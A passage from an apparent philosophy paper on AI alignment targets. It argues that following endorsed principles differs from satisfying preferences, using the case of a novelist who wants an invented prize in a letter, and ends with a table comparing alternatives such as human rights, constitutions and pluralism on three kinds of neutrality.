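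Pluralism works less well for actions than for answers. The assistant can describe several views on the invented prize, but the letter to the agents will either mention a prize or not. An assistant that matched the public's rate of lying would do little to reassure someone who thinks lying is wrong.

### Whether every alternative returns to preferences

The chair can point out that somebody has to say which rights matter, which value is wiser and which norms they could accept, and that developers can learn this only from what people say and do. Leibo and colleagues themselves write that humans ultimately make all judgements about whether an AI system is behaving appropriately. In the chair's view, the alternatives are therefore preference satisfaction with added procedure.

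He is right that they all depend on human judgement. They also have many of the same problems as preference data. People may call one values card wiser than another because of how a chatbot worded it, and a vote on principles needs rules for who votes and how to count the votes. But relying on people's judgements doesn't mean aiming to satisfy their preferences. A historian relies on witnesses to find out what happened, and their approval of her book doesn't show that she succeeded.

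Wanting an outcome is also different from endorsing a principle. The novelist can want his letter to mention a prize he didn't win and still agree that assistants should not invent facts. An assistant would write the false line if it aimed to satisfy his preference about the outcome, but not if it followed the principle he endorses.

The chair could weigh the novelist's support for the principle as one more preference. By that method, if the false line is worth 10 to him and upholding the principle is worth 4, the assistant should invent the prize. But someone who endorses a rule against inventing facts doesn't normally mean that a large enough benefit cancels it. The novelist can withdraw his support and argue for a different rule, which would apply to everyone, including writers competing with him for the same agents.

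The difference also affects the incentive to manipulate people. A system that maximises satisfaction can gain by changing what people want, while one that simply follows a rule against inventing facts gains nothing by making people fonder of the rule. The incentive returns if the developer tells the system to maximise the number of people who endorse its conduct, so replacing "preference" with "endorsement" does not by itself protect against manipulation.

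Sometimes a person endorses a rule only because he prefers its outcome. A member who gets up at five may support "first come, first served" because he is always first. A developer can check by asking whether he would still support the rule if he worked nights. This resembles Rawls's test for a truce. People may not answer honestly, however, or may not know the answer.

The chair can still reply that anyone who endorses one rule over another ranks the two and so has a preference. This is true if "preference" covers any attitude that ranks options. But in that sense, a committee that votes to maximise members' pleasure or to obey scripture is also following its preferences, so the reply gives no reason to choose the chair's target over either of those.

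Edelman and colleagues reverse the argument. A developer could ask people to make endless comparisons, so she needs some idea of what people value to choose among them. To find out whether someone values integrity, she has to ask about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure, and she must already understand integrity to pick those cases. The chair could answer that the requests people happen to send are enough. Using them would avoid some of the theory, but if most are for help with things like cover letters, the system might learn very little about integrity.

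### The alternatives compared

The table applies three of the earlier tests to the targets, with preferences included for comparison. The entries are judgements about typical versions of each target, and a careful developer could improve on several of them.

| Target | Justificatory neutrality | Outcome neutrality | Procedural neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying preferences | Each theory accepts it on different conditions | Favours whatever people readily choose | Depends on who supplies the comparisons and how developers combine them |
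| Human rights | Strong for bans on grave harm, weaker for positive rights | Leaves most everyday choices open | Weak so far for AI codes, many of them from companies |
| Principles from behind the veil | Weak for people who cannot set their convictions aside | Depends on the choosers' attitude to risk | Equal by design, but nobody actually takes part |
| Primary goods | Fairly strong, since most plans need them | Favours individual plans over communal ones | Depends on who draws up the list |
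| Principles chosen by vote | Weak for those who lose | Favours what the majority values | Strong among those who can vote |
| Norms for each role | Strong for narrow roles, weaker for general assistants | Can preserve bad customs | Depends on bargaining power |
| Moral graph and thick models of value | Fairly strong, but hedonists and some believers may object | Favours considered values over tastes | Good for the moral graph's participants, untested for most thick models |
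| Fixed minimum | Strong on accuracy, weaker on lawfulness | Favours truth and competence over comfort | Weak, since experts set it |
| Written constitution | Strong while the wording is vague | Depends on how the model interprets it | Weak unless the public helps to write it |
| Overton pluralism | Fairly strong for questions, weak for actions | Favours views inside the window | Depends on who sets the window |
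| Steerable pluralism | Strong for advice to oneself, weak when others bear the cost | Reinforces what each user already values | Each user chooses for herself, but outsiders have no say |
| Distributional pluralism | Weak for anyone who thinks popularity does not make a view right | Favours common views in proportion to their numbers | Fairly strong within the reference group |
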